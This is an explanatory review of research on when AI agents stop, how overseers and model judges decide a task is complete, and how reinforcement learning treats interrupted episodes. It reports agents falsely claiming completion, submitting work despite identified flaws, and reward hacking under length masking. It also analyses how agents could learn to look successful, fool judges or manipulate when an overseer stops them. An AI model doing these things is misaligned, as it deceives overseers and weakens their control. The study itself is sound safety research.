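| Fei and colleagues | The agent gave up at the first sign of trouble | 129 of 800 runs (16%) |
| Vasudevan and colleagues | The agent called "finish" with required work still open | 744 of 1,974 runs (38%), or 71% of incomplete runs |
| *DevicesWorld* | The agent declared the task complete, but the result failed a check | 58% of failed runs |
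| *FDE-Bench* | The agent submitted its work, but the work failed | About 65% of 313 failed runs |

The last two rows probably overstate how often agents stopped too soon, because both include agents that did the wrong thing thoroughly and then stopped. Many agents in FDE-Bench apparently made the opposite error, solving the task but not submitting it before the episode ended. Step or time limits ended 226 episodes, and in 123 of these the agent's work passed when the researchers replayed it.

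The clearest example of stopping too soon comes from Fei and colleagues. An agent running on the model Qwen3.7-max had to carry out a research project without human help, from the first idea to a reviewed report. It stopped after four turns, or about 65 seconds, when it had stated a hypothesis and what would count as evidence against it. It said it had completed the first stage and was ready for its next instruction. It had not written any code for an experiment or run one, and it scored zero.

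The case does not fit Fei and colleagues' definition well, because the agent had not run into trouble. A second run with the same model suggests a better explanation. In that run, the agent started a forecasting job in the background and then asked what to focus on next. Nobody was there to answer, and the software shut the job down. The researchers concluded that the agent had mistaken an unattended run for a chat. Ending a turn in a chat is only a pause, because the user can reply, but here it ended the episode. A habit that works well with a person present could therefore end an episode early when nobody is there, even if no reward had ever favoured stopping early.

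How often agents end a task too early varies a lot between models. Fei and colleagues found premature termination in 6 of 100 runs with Claude Sonnet 5 and 44 of 100 with GPT-5 mini. Those two models used different agent software, which may account for some of the gap, but the six models that ran in the same software, Claude Code, still ranged from 6 to 23. The exact numbers are uncertain because a model labelled the runs, and the researchers consider this kind of label less reliable than labels based on concrete evidence, such as a missing file. They also recorded 108 further runs in which the failure was only partly present.

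Much more often, in 660 of the same 800 runs, the agent reviewed its own report, correctly identified a serious flaw, and submitted the report with its conclusion unchanged. Fei and colleagues point out that nothing in the system required the review to have any effect. They suggest that if an agent has called its result uninterpretable, the software could refuse the report until either the result or the claim changes. The overseer would then use its control over when the episode ends to keep the agent from finishing too early.

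### Why agents stop early

Vasudevan and colleagues provide some evidence about the cause. Their agents had a budget of 150 actions, and only 219 of the 1,053 incomplete runs reached it. In 97% of the runs that finished early, the agent had tried to change something in the simulated case, so the agents had generally started on the work. When the researchers gave two models a route they had verified would solve each case, the share of runs that reached every required outcome and broke no rules rose from 30% to 92% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and from 44% to 97% for Muse Spark 1.2.

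These agents could carry out long plans. They seem to have stopped mainly because they couldn't work out what to do next or didn't realize the task was unfinished. This counts against the idea that they stopped to save effort. It doesn't rule out a learned preference for stopping, though, since an agent with that preference might still finish a task if given a complete list of steps.

The agents' final reports were often wrong too. Of 717 reports that clearly claimed the case was complete, 233 came from runs that had not reached all the required outcomes. The claims of Claude Opus 5 were right 88% of the time and those of Claude Haiku 4.5 only 30%. (The people who labelled the reports often disagreed at first about what a report claimed, and other reviewers had to settle those cases.)

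Vasudevan and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Laksh Advani on agents that falsely report success. On τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, false reports of success made up 45–48% of failures when only the agent could act on the shared system, and 3% when the user could act on it too. Advani's tasks also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive, but a user who does part of the work may be more likely to notice that something is still broken.

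*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) sorts agents' last recorded thoughts into categories, using a task in which the agent ends the episode by claiming a reward, an action labelled "eat." Some agents weighed pros and cons, while others wrote about craving, exhaustion or boredom, or what they should allow themselves to do. Others had misunderstood the rules. The researchers treat these passages as text that accompanies the behaviour, not as direct evidence of its cause. An agent that writes that it is tired may only be repeating what people say when they give up.

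The agents ended their own episodes, so none of these counts is evidence that an agent influenced an overseer. The researchers also did not train the agents on these tasks, so the counts reflect habits the models already had and do not show how the models acquired them.

### When a model decides that the work is complete

Some systems no longer let the agent decide when its work is done. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) describes a feature, now offered by major AI platforms, in which a person sets a goal and a separate small model judges after every turn whether the agent has met it. This model is an overseer, but it usually has access only to what the agent has put into the conversation. If the agent writes that sales have improved, the model can assess whether the claim is plausible, but it can't check the sales figures.

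In a small pilot, Park and Choi compared an agent's claims of improvement with measured results. The agent repeatedly changed a piece of work, and a simulation of users, hidden from the agent, measured whether each change helped. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but the measured result stayed the same or got worse in 56% of them. When the system relied on the agent's claims to decide which changes to accept, it accepted all of them, and later changes lowered the result by 19% from its best.

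A separate judge did better, but not by enough. Although it could read the whole work, the latest changes and its own earlier verdicts, 44% of the changes it accepted made the measured result worse, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements. When Park and Choi gave the same judge a task in which success was visible in the work itself, it accepted no false progress. They conclude that a stronger judge won't help if it can't see the relevant evidence. In a further test, a verdict based on the right evidence was almost as useful as the measurements themselves. The agent scored 110 on average when it learned only whether the user simulation had accepted each change, compared with 113 when it had the full numbers.

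The judges in this pilot accepted or rejected individual changes but did not end the run. A judge that ends a run when it believes the goal has been met would depend on the same evidence, and a mistake would be more serious because the agent would have no later cycle to correct it.

Work on agents that operate a computer through its screen suggests the same. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a model judge and a hard-coded checking program each evaluated 120 completed runs. The judge agreed with human reviewers on 95 runs and the program on 113. A document can look right on the screen when the application has stored something else, and the program could read the stored version directly.

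Developers have tried to make judges harder to satisfy. *CANDID* (2026) tests a verifier that runs only when the agent proposes that it is done. The verifier lets the episode end only if the screen or the agent's recent actions directly show that every requirement is met. It rejects ambiguous or unsupported claims, and the agent then has to keep working. In *VeriCUA* (2026), the agent ends its own run and a judge scores it afterwards. The judge can answer "uncertain" and send a second model, called a probe, to inspect the computer and report back. The probe may not repair the agent's work.

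A strict verifier can still fail if the agent can propose to stop as often as it likes. If a verifier wrongly accepts an unfinished task 10% of the time and its errors are independent, an agent that proposes to stop seven times has a 1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 52% chance of getting an unfinished task accepted. Real errors are probably not independent, since a verifier that rejects a claim once may well reject the same claim again. But an agent that words the claim differently each time might find a version that passes, much as the Road Runner agent found a corner where the blocker didn't recognize the danger.

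The pilot doesn't test whether agents learn to do this, because Park and Choi used the same agent under every judge and did not train it on the verdicts. Their results do show that model judges make the kind of mistake a learner could exploit. The experiment still needed is one in which a judge's approval both ends the episode and earns the agent the reward.

### Cutting off runs that look likely to fail

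An overseer may also stop an agent because it expects the run to fail. Pham, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026), in *AgentStop*, built such an overseer for agents that run on a laptop, where a long failed attempt drains the battery. The overseer is a small classifier that runs once, after a chosen step, and estimates the agent's chance of success. Its inputs are the probabilities the model gave to its least likely words, how much the model wrote at each step, and how much each step repeated the one before. The overseer ends the run if the estimated chance of success is too low.

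Using a classifier to end runs early reduced the energy wasted on failed runs by 15–20% on difficult question-answering and coding tasks. The classifier also ended some runs that would have succeeded, amounting to less than 5% of all successful runs.

In this system the overseer controls when the episode ends, and the agent's behaviour affects that decision. But Pham and colleagues trained the classifier on records of the agent's earlier runs, and did not train the agent with the classifier in place. If someone did, the agent would presumably earn nothing when it was cut off, so it would gain by lowering the stop probability. It could do that by solving tasks better. It could also delay the ending by looking successful, writing shorter and less repetitive steps in words it was surer of, whether or not the task was going well.

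In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to fix software bugs, using unfinished runs. They ended every run after at most 40 steps, and the agent had no influence over when it was stopped. A judge scored each partial run against criteria such as whether the agent had found the relevant code or recovered from a wrong turn. A stronger model had written these criteria in advance by comparing earlier runs that passed the final tests with runs that failed.

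The agents trained on partial runs fixed 51.6% of the bugs in a separate set, compared with 49.7% for agents trained on complete runs and real test results, and 44.5% before training. Training on partial runs used about half as many tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes. The difference in bugs fixed between the two methods is small, and the reported error margins do not cover how much the results might change if the researchers repeated the training.

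The agents couldn't affect the stop, but they could still learn to make the first 40 steps look promising, and the judge seems vulnerable to this. When two runs at the same bug got different test results, the judge ranked them in the same order as the tests only 60.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Yao and colleagues think the mismatch may come partly from the judge's errors and partly from good early work that later steps spoiled. Even if the agents learned to please the judge, they still got better at fixing bugs, which they had to do in full at test time.

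## How should the learning algorithm treat an overseer's stop?

At the end of every episode, a learning algorithm that bootstraps needs a value to replace the rewards that might have followed. Pardo and colleagues worked out the right value for fixed time limits, and part of their argument also applies when an overseer chooses when to stop.

After each step, the algorithm moves its value estimate toward a number called the target. Suppose the agent earns a reward r, arrives in a new situation s′, and the episode ends there. If the algorithm treats the ending as a termination, the target is

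r.

If it treats the ending as a truncation, the target is

r + γV(s′),

where V(s′) is the learner's estimate of the continuation value from s′. The second formula is also the target for an ordinary step in the middle of an episode. A learner that uses it at an ending therefore learns what it would have learned from that step if the episode had gone on.

### Time limits that belong to the task

Pardo and colleagues illustrate a real deadline with a game that has two positions, A and B. The agent starts in A, where it can wait for no reward or jump to B for a reward of 1. It can never leave B, and it loses 1 for every further step there. The best plan is to wait and then jump on the last step. An agent that can't tell how much time is left can't learn this plan, because A looks the same at every step. The best it can do is never jump.

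The remedy is to include the remaining time in the agent's observations, which Pardo and colleagues call time-awareness. The learner then treats the deadline as a termination, because later rewards don't count. At every other step, it uses its value estimate for the next state s′ with one less step remaining.

They tried this on 19 simulated control tasks, using PPO, a common learning algorithm. On several tasks, the time-aware agents learned more reliably and scored higher. Ordinary agents often kept pace at first and then stopped improving. As they got better at staying upright, they reached the time limit more often and got different returns in situations that looked alike to them. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, with a limit of 300 steps, the time-aware agent learned to hop efficiently and throw itself forward just before time ran out. The extra distance counted toward its score, and the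 episode ended before the fall that would have followed. An ordinary agent trained without discounting learned to stay in place and collect the bonus for staying alive.

### Time limits that only serve training

Pardo and colleagues argue that when engineers impose a time limit only to vary the agent's practice, the learner should use the truncation target whenever time runs out. They call this partial-episode bootstrapping.

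They compared the treatments in a small grid with two goals, which give rewards of 50 and 20. Each move gives a reward of −1, and staying put gives 0. An episode ends at a goal or after three steps, and the discount factor is 0.99. Suppose the agent steps into the cell next to the larger goal just as time runs out. One more move would have earned −1 + 50 = 49. The learning target for the agent's last step is −1 if the algorithm treats the timeout as a termination. If it treats the timeout as a truncation, the target also includes the discounted value of the next move, which makes it −1 + 0.99 × 49 = 47.51.

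A learner that can't see the clock and treats every timeout as a termination gets a mixture of the two. Pardo and colleagues calculate that time runs out on about a third of such moves, so the estimate settles near

2/3 × 47.51 + 1/3 × (−1) = 31.34.

The loss compounds with distance. Four moves from the larger goal, the same calculation gives it a value of about 12. An agent that is also one move from the smaller goal would choose the smaller one, which is worth 19. With truncation targets, the larger goal is still worth 44.6 at that distance.

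The trained agents behaved as this arithmetic suggests. The ordinary agent always headed for the nearest goal, even when it didn't have enough time to get there. The time-aware agent went to the nearest goal if it could reach it and otherwise stayed put. The agent trained with partial-episode bootstrapping always headed for the larger goal, which is the best strategy for an agent that will be able to keep going, though a poor one if the game really ends after three steps.

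Pardo and colleagues then trained Hopper and Walker2d, a two-legged robot, in episodes of 300 steps and tested them in episodes of up to a million. Agents with partial-episode bootstrapping did much better than ordinary agents, including those trained with a limit of 1,000 steps. One Hopper agent trained in 200-step episodes kept hopping for the full million steps, or about two hours. In a third task, a ball had to push a cube to a target, and then a new target appeared. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough for one target, and tests lasted 1,000. The bootstrapping agent again reached far more targets than the ordinary one.

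Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, tested the same correction with a different learning algorithm and physics simulator, averaging over ten runs. It helped there too, most of all for Ant and HalfCheetah, two simulated animals that reach the 1,000-step limit more readily than the others. This is to be expected, because the correction only affects episodes that reach the limit, and an agent that falls over after 200 steps never does.

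Mislabelled endings also harm learners that store and reuse old experiences. The places where time runs out change with the agent's behaviour, so the stored endings become misleading. Pardo and colleagues found that, in a grid with a 200-step limit, an ordinary learner got much worse as its store grew, while the size of the store hardly affected a learner that bootstrapped at the limit. The places where an overseer stops an agent would also shift as the agent improved.

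### How software records the two endings

To run these experiments, Pardo and colleagues had to remove a component of the OpenAI Gym interface because it turned every timeout into a termination. Towers and colleagues describe Gym's successor, Gymnasium, in which a task reports a termination when it reaches a final state, such as success or failure. A separate component, which Gymnasium wraps around tasks by default, counts the steps and reports a truncation at the limit. The learning algorithm can then use the target that matches the type of ending.

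The algorithm also needs the right continuation value, which is easy to get wrong. Zehnder (2026), in *rl-triton*, a library that speeds up these calculations, points out that training software often stores episodes one after another, so the record after a truncated step belongs to the next episode. The programmer therefore has to supply the interrupted episode's value separately. For the drafting assistant, this is the value of the draft as it stood when the reviewer closed the session, not the value of the blank page at the start of the next one.

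### What changes when an overseer chooses the stop

Time-awareness has no direct equivalent when an overseer chooses when to stop, because nobody knows in advance how many steps remain. Engineers could instead let the agent observe whatever the stop depends on, such as how much patience the overseer has left, and treat the stop as part of the task. The agent would then learn to manage the overseer's patience. This may be fine for an assistant that ought to respect people's time, but less attractive when the overseer is there to catch dangerous behaviour.

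Truncation has the opposite effect. As an earlier section showed, the value of an action is r + hG + (1 − h)γV, where h is the stop probability and G is the payoff at the stop. If the stop itself carries no reward, a termination label sets G to zero, and the value of the action is

r + (1 − h)γV.

The agent therefore has reason to avoid the stop when V is positive, as the simulated lander did, and to seek it when V is negative. A truncation label sets G to γV, which gives

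r + hγV + (1 − h)γV = r + γV.

The stop probability has disappeared. V no longer depends on later stops either, because the learner applies the same rule to every later step.

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the agent can choose between two behaviors. The overseer stops it with a 10% chance per step under the first and a 30% chance under the second. With termination targets, the first behavior has a value of 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9) = 5.26 and the second 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.7) = 2.70, so the agent learns to avoid the stop. If the reward is −1 instead, the values are −5.26 and −2.70, and the agent learns to seek the stop. With truncation targets, both behaviors have a value of 10 when the reward is 1 and −10 when it is −1.

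If the estimates of continuation value are accurate, the agent learns as though the overseer never stopped an episode. Proposals to compensate an agent for a stop use the same calculation, but they give the agent the continuation value as actual reward.

This also means the agent learns nothing from the stop. A pupil driver trained this way would not learn to keep away from cyclists just because the instructor kept braking. Engineers who want the agent to avoid the stop can add a penalty p, which makes the value r + γV − hp. They then choose the size of the incentive, whereas under a termination label it depends on how much reward the agent had ahead of it.

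### When the estimate is wrong

The stop probability cancels out only if V(s′) is accurate. Pardo and colleagues say their method is valid for any early ending that isn't part of the task, but warn that it needs reliable predictions. Each stop by an overseer makes such predictions harder to learn because it prevents the learner from seeing what would have happened next.

Suppose an instructor always brakes when a self-driving car reaches the edge of a quay. The car has never experienced the fall, so it estimates the value of being at the edge from roads that look similar, and that estimate may well be high. If the algorithm treats each stop as a truncation, its learning target reuses this estimate, and nothing corrects it. The car could learn that driving toward the water is good. Treating the stop as a termination would at least keep the imagined future rewards out of the target.

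These errors might even teach an agent to seek the stop. Training favours actions that lead to situations with high estimates, including situations that the learner overrates. Normally the agent carries on, the rewards turn out lower than estimated, and the estimate falls. If the overseer tends to stop the agent in those situations, the lower rewards never arrive and the estimate stays too high. The drafting assistant might learn to produce impressive outlines that make the reviewer close the session, while the learner keeps crediting it with the excellent application it expected to follow. No experiment covered here has tested this, but it follows from the update rule.

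Hopper and Walker2d were favourable cases because a steady gait repeats itself, so the robot's situation at step 300 resembles many earlier ones from which the episode continued. But round six of a funding application may look nothing like round two. If the reviewer closes most sessions by round three, the learner will have few examples to estimate the value of a fourth round. Pardo and colleagues suggest starting episodes from varied situations so that the learner sees more of the task. An overseer could also let a random share of episodes run on, if that is safe.

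Some stops are final. If the reviewer closes the session because the application is finished, labeling the stop a truncation gives the assistant credit for revisions that nobody will ask for. If she closes it because the draft quotes a donor's medical records, the same label adds an estimate of how well the rest of the session would have gone, which hides the damage. Both endings should count as terminations, with a reward for the first and a penalty for the second. A session that ends because her workday is over should count as a truncation. To make these distinctions, the reviewer has to record why she stopped, and the assistant may then learn to influence which reason she gives.

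### Language models that run out of space

Engineers who train language models by reinforcement learning usually cap how much a model can write in one response. The cap is fixed and no overseer chooses it, but the model can write longer or shorter responses, which affects whether it reaches the cap. Since 2025, several teams have compared ways of treating cut-off responses, and their models learned noticeably different habits.

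Many of them use an algorithm called GRPO, or a variant of it, which keeps no value estimates. For each question, the model writes a group of responses, and the algorithm scores each one against the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Without V(s′), the algorithm can't compute the truncation target. It can instead score a cut-off response as a failure, which treats the cut-off as a termination, or set the response's advantage to zero, so that it has no direct effect on the update. Researchers call the second option masking, or overlong filtering.

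Masking looks like truncation but has a different effect. A truncation target would credit a cut-off response with the reward it was likely to get, whereas masking treats it as exactly average. A response heading for a wrong answer therefore does better by running into the limit than by finishing.

Suppose a model writes ten responses to a question. Three are right and earn 1, three are wrong and earn 0, and four hit the limit. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation, the advantages are:

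| Treatment of cut-off responses | Right | Wrong | Cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored as failures | +0.7 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Masked, but counted as zeros in the average | +0.7 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Masked and left out of the average | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compares all three treatments on a model with 7 billion parameters and a limit of about 8,000 tokens. It starts from a simple identity:

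overall accuracy = share of responses finished × accuracy of finished responses.

In the example, that is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. A model can improve by finishing more often or by answering better. When the Skywork team scored cut-off responses as failures, the model first learned to finish. At the start of one training run, about 40% of responses hit the limit. This share fell sharply over the first 100 steps, while the accuracy of the finished responses dropped before it began to recover.

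When the team masked cut-off responses and left them out of the average, the accuracy of finished responses rose, as intended. But the share of responses hitting the limit climbed steadily and overall accuracy fell, which the report calls an apparent form of reward hacking. In the example, if all three wrong responses ran on until the limit, the accuracy of finished responses would rise from 50% to 100% while overall accuracy stayed at 30%. Masking cut-off responses but counting them in the average gave results in between. That fits the table, where finished responses have an average advantage of +0.2 under this method (second row) but zero when cut-off responses are left out of the average (third row), so only the former still favours finishing.

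With a limit of 32,000 tokens, all three versions reached the same accuracy, but the version that scored cut-off responses as failures used far fewer tokens, so the team chose not to mask cut-off responses. In the main training run, the first stage shortened the average response from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400 with similar accuracy. When the team later raised the limit, responses grew longer again and accuracy improved, so the pressure to finish early had not done lasting harm.

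Other teams found that masking helped. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used it to raise a model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 30% to 36%. The paper argues that penalizing sound reasoning only for its length confuses the model. Later adding a penalty that grows gradually before the limit raised the score from 38% to 41%. This penalty starts at 16,384 tokens and rises linearly to 1 at 20,480, so a response of 18,432 tokens loses 0.5. A gradual penalty signals to the model that a response is nearing the limit, while a hard cut-off treats a response one token too long the same as one that would never have ended.

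The size of the limit seems to explain much of the disagreement. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) compares masking with penalties as the limit rises in four stages. At about 8,000 tokens, where roughly 30% of responses initially exceeded the limit, masking clearly helped. It helped less at 16,000 and made almost no difference at 24,000. At 32,000, the model trained with penalties did better, scoring 71.4% against 70.2% on the 2024 AIME and 48.0% against 45.1% on a set of coding problems. It also wrote more concisely. When the researchers allowed both models 64,000 tokens, it stayed ahead, though by less on the mathematics tests.

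*Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) reports a similar pattern. Masking clearly helped at a limit of 8,000 tokens, while at 20,000 responses tended to be longer and the mask mostly removed unproductive ones that the model could learn little from. A tight limit cuts off many good answers, and scoring those as failures is misleading. A response that still hasn't finished under a generous limit is more likely to be repeating itself, so the penalty is mostly justified.

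Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, tried to separate the two kinds of response while training models to write code. They masked a random share of the cut-off responses that had not given a wrong answer and whose last 128 tokens did not repeat the previous 128. More masking made responses lengthen faster and settle closer to the length limit. Performance rose quickly and then fell with complete masking, whereas with partial masking it rose for longer and both peaked and finished higher.

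### Agents that run out of turns

The same choice arises for agents that work over many turns. In *Mini-o3*, Lai, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to find small details in large images by zooming in repeatedly. They allowed only six turns during training to save time, and at first more than 20% of runs used all six. Scoring those runs as zero taught the model to answer too early.

Lai and colleagues masked those runs but still counted them in the group average, as in the second row of the table. The model then learned to keep searching. In tests that allowed more turns, 14.2% of its correct answers on the hardest images took eight turns or more, compared with 1.1% for a model trained without masking. The masked model's accuracy kept rising as they increased the limit from 4 turns to 32. As with Hopper, short training episodes produced an agent that could work for much longer, because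 the learning algorithm did not treat reaching the limit as a failure.

*Video-o3* (2026) uses the same method for finding clues in long videos. *Training Multi-Image Vision Agents via End2End Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also masks runs that exceed the limits or give no answer, to keep training stable. *Goal-Directed Search Outperforms Goal-Agnostic Memory Compression in Long-Context Memory Tasks* (2025) instead gives a reward of −1 to an agent that runs out of turns without answering, to teach it to recognize when it has enough information. But if a wrong answer scores about zero, an agent that is running out of turns should always guess.

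Two projects on coding agents reached opposite conclusions about masking. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) masks every run that reaches its limit on text, time or steps, so the agent can earn reward only by deliberately submitting its work. The developers were worried about agents that fix a bug by accident and then edit random files. If such a run still passed the tests, training would reinforce the pointless edits too. They report that masking prevented or delayed a collapse in reward, and that the agent began taking more steps while writing less at each one.

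When *SWE-Master* (2026) tried this strategy, reward fell continuously and training collapsed. The paper attributes the difference to its harder data and to its starting point, an agent that had already learned from many long demonstrations. Its alternative sorts endings by cause. If the agent submits its work and passes the tests, it earns 1. If it runs out of time, text or turns, the system submits whatever it has, and a pass earns 0.5. If the computer running the task fails, *SWE-Master* masks the run, because the agent did not cause the failure. Testing unfinished work seems sensible, since more than half of the runs that hit a limit in FDE-Bench contained a working solution.

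Half credit changes how much risk the agent should take. Suppose its current fix has a 60% chance of being right, and more testing would raise that to 80% but might use up the remaining turns. If a cut-off run earns nothing, further testing is worthwhile only when the chance of running out is below 25%. With half credit, it is worthwhile up to 50%. SWE-Master also makes the agent time-aware by telling it after every turn how many remain. Before reinforcement learning, the agent tended to submit early. Afterwards, its runs most often took 120 to 140 of the 150 turns allowed, and it fixed 61.4% of the bugs in a standard test set, up from 57.8%. The researchers changed several things at once, so it isn't clear how much the countdown contributed, but a time-aware agent should use most of its turns and usually submit before the deadline, as this one did.

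All of these limits are fixed, and masking would be riskier with an overseer. Suppose the charity discards every session that the reviewer closes early. The assistant would then gain by getting her to close sessions where it expects a below-average score and to keep open those where it expects a good one. Scoring the closed sessions as zero would remove the first incentive but strengthen the second. To remove both, the engineers would need to estimate what each interrupted session was worth, either with a judge that scores unfinished work or by having copies of the assistant finish the session with a simulated reviewer. The judge that Yao and colleagues used on unfinished coding runs ranked them only somewhat better than chance, so such estimates may still be too weak to make an agent indifferent to the stop.

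## What do agents learn when a person can halt them?

When an overseer can halt an agent during training, the agent usually learns to avoid being halted. It earns reward only while it runs, or it receives a penalty for each stop, so its total reward is higher if nobody halts it. Avoiding stops may make the agent better at its task or only keep it from doing things the overseer objects to, depending on what the overseer stops it for.

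### Learning what makes a passenger stop the car

Tennenholtz and colleagues model this situation as a Termination Markov Decision Process. An ordinary Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement-learning task, assumes that what happens next depends only on the present situation and the agent's action. An overseer who remembers earlier actions breaks that assumption. In the formula from the first section, the stop probability rises with C, the running total of the hidden costs of the agent's actions, and falls with b, the overseer's initial tolerance. After the stop, the agent receives no further reward.

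A passenger might put up with three pointless lane changes and stop the car at the fourth, although the fourth was no worse than the first. A car that observes only the road can't anticipate this. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that a car that knows its present situation and C, the passenger's accumulated discomfort, can do as well as one that remembers the whole trip.

The car never observes C, so it infers the hidden costs from when the passenger stops it. A single stop is weak evidence of which action caused it, but every step without a stop is evidence too. The method therefore cuts each episode into overlapping stretches, one ending at each step. If the passenger stops the car at step 50, the learner gets 49 stretches that did not end in a stop and one that did. A neural network assigns a cost to every action, adds up the costs over a stretch, and uses the formula to predict the chance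 of a stop. Training adjusts the costs until the predictions fit the recorded stretches, so actions that often come shortly before a stop get high costs.

In the mathematical version of the method, the maximum error in an action's estimated cost shrinks with the square root of the number of times the agent has tried that action in that situation. The agent learns most slowly when the overseer stops the episode almost immediately or almost never, because one more mistake then barely changes the probability of a stop.

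The practical version, TermPG, trains three cost networks and uses the lowest of their estimates, so that the agent isn't put off actions it has rarely tried. It gives the estimated total to the agent as an extra observation. It also uses the total to set the discount factor. Instead of a fixed γ, TermPG discounts the future by the chance that the overseer lets the episode continue. If h is the stop probability, the value of an action is

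r + (1 − h)V,

where h rises with C. This is the formula from the second section with a payoff of zero at the stop and no other discounting.

In the driving experiments, b was 6 and the overseer forgot any cost more than 30 decisions old. With no recent costs, the chance of a stop is about 0.25% per decision, so the car has a 93% chance of getting through the next 30 without a stop. After three mistakes that cost 1 each, the chance of a stop rises to 4.7% per decision, and the chance of getting through 30 decisions falls to about 23%. A reward 30 decisions away therefore loses three quarters of its value, which gives the car a strong incentive to avoid those mistakes.

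The researchers tested TermPG in Backseat Driver, a driving game they built in which a car earns reward for overtaking others on an endless five-lane road. In one experiment, the passenger secretly disliked coins on the road, and each coin the car picked up added 1 to C.

In the other experiment, the dislikes came from people. Five people watched recordings of cars that drove with varying skill and stopped the playback whenever the driving became uncomfortable. The researchers kept this instruction vague so that people could follow their own judgment. Many of the stops came when a car switched back and forth between lanes for no apparent reason. The researchers trained a model on the 512 stops they collected and used it as the passenger while new cars learned to drive. The average rewards over five training runs were:

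| Method | Passenger who dislikes coins | Passenger modelled on people |
|---|---|---|
| Standard learner | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| Standard learner with a memory | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| Standard learner, penalized for each stop | 5.9 | 7.4 |
| TermPG | 8.7 | 8.3 |
| TermPG with a fixed discount factor | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| TermPG, penalized for its estimated costs | 6.0 | 11.8 |

The learner with a memory had all the information it needed to predict stops, yet did no better than the standard learner. TermPG seems to have gained from its explicit model of the overseer, and much of the gain disappeared when the researchers held the discount factor constant. The results vary by about one point between runs, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

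TermPG also helped in simplified Atari games where the researchers made up the overseer's dislikes. In Breakout, where the overseer disliked seeing the paddle at the edge of the screen, TermPG scored 8.2, compared with 1.4 for the standard learner. In Asterix, TermPG made almost no difference.

The five people never watched the cars that learned from their stops. A real passenger might grow more tolerant as the driving improved, or start to object to other things, but the preferences in the model stayed fixed. A memory that cuts off sharply after 30 decisions isn't very realistic either. A later model, in *Reinforcement Learning with History-Dependent Dynamic Contexts* (Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues, 2023), lets the effect of past events fade gradually.

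### Avoiding the stop without doing the task

The cars in Backseat Driver learned from the stops and also from a reward for overtaking. Pronovost and colleagues study agents that have no task reward and must learn from the stops. They compare their method with the one proposed in *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023), which uses a person's interventions as the reward. In the comparison, an agent trained with RLIF gets −1 when the overseer stops it and 0 otherwise. RLIF is attractive because nobody has to write a reward function, and the agent can become better at the task than the person who supervised it.

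In one experiment, an agent controlled a simulated lunar lander, and the overseer stopped it only if it descended too fast near the ground. Under RLIF, an agent gets a reward of 0 whether it lands gently or never goes near the ground. The RLIF agents learned to stay in the air.

The same could happen to the charity's drafting assistant from earlier sections. If the reviewer closes a session only when a draft quotes a donor's medical records, an assistant that learns only from closures could avoid them by writing about an irrelevant topic, such as the weather.

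Pronovost and colleagues use geometry to explain the problem. They describe each policy by how often it visits each situation and what it does there, so that every policy is a point in a solid shape with flat sides. The rate of stops changes evenly across the shape, so the policies with the fewest stops form a corner, an edge or a whole face. If the overseer stops the agent whenever it departs from the best action, only the best policy avoids every stop, so the agent has to find that policy to avoid being stopped. If the overseer stops the agent only for one action in one situation, a large face of policies avoids every stop, and many of them are useless.

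The researchers call an overseer informative if the policies with the fewest stops are all about equally good at the task. *Mo' States Mo' Problems* (2019) describes a way to build an automatic overseer that should be fairly informative. The method counts how often an expert's recorded runs pass through each situation, then stops the learner in the situations the expert visits least, up to a set limit. For example, a lander that never came down would soon reach situations the expert rarely visits.

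With a less informative overseer, the agent needs some other way to choose among the policies that avoid stops. Pronovost and colleagues prove that no method works for every task, because whichever policy it picks, another policy on the same face is better for some task. RLIF's method is unhelpful because its learning algorithm includes a small bonus for varied behaviour, which favours the more random policies among those that avoid stops.

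Their own method, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), starts from a policy that already has some skill, for example from copying an expert. At each step the agent's reward is

−(1 if the overseer stops it) − ω × (difference from the starting policy).

The difference measures how far the agent's action probabilities have moved from those of the starting policy. Its weight, ω, is small (0.001 for the lander). Among policies that avoid stops, RIFT therefore favours the one closest to the starting policy.

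The RIFT agents landed, although they had the same overseer as the RLIF agents, which stayed in the air. With a stricter overseer that stopped even descents at the expert's usual speed, the RIFT agents learned to come down more slowly than either the expert or their starting policy, and some circled back for a second attempt after a failed landing. In these cases, the agents learned something new about the task by avoiding the stop.

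RIFT depends on a starting policy that contains information about the task beyond what the stops provide. To check this, Pronovost and colleagues built a starting policy that had learned only from stops. It succeeded almost half the time, but RIFT barely improved it, as their theory predicted.

### Slow and mistaken overseers

People take time to react, so Pronovost and colleagues also tested overseers that stopped the lander some number of steps after its mistake. Here the overseer could object anywhere, not just near the ground. It compared each action with the best one available and decided to stop the agent if the action was too much worse. The success rates, measured with no overseer present, were:

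| Delay in steps | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| 8 | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| 32 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 64 | 0.02 | 0.99 |

The RLIF results varied a lot between runs, with margins of about ±0.2 for most delays up to 20 steps, so the rise between 8 and 20 steps is probably noise. The collapse at 32 steps is much clearer. With a long delay, the penalty falls on whatever the agent is doing when the stop arrives, which may be a sensible attempt to recover. RIFT receives the same misplaced penalties, but the pull toward the starting policy keeps it from abandoning sensible behaviour.

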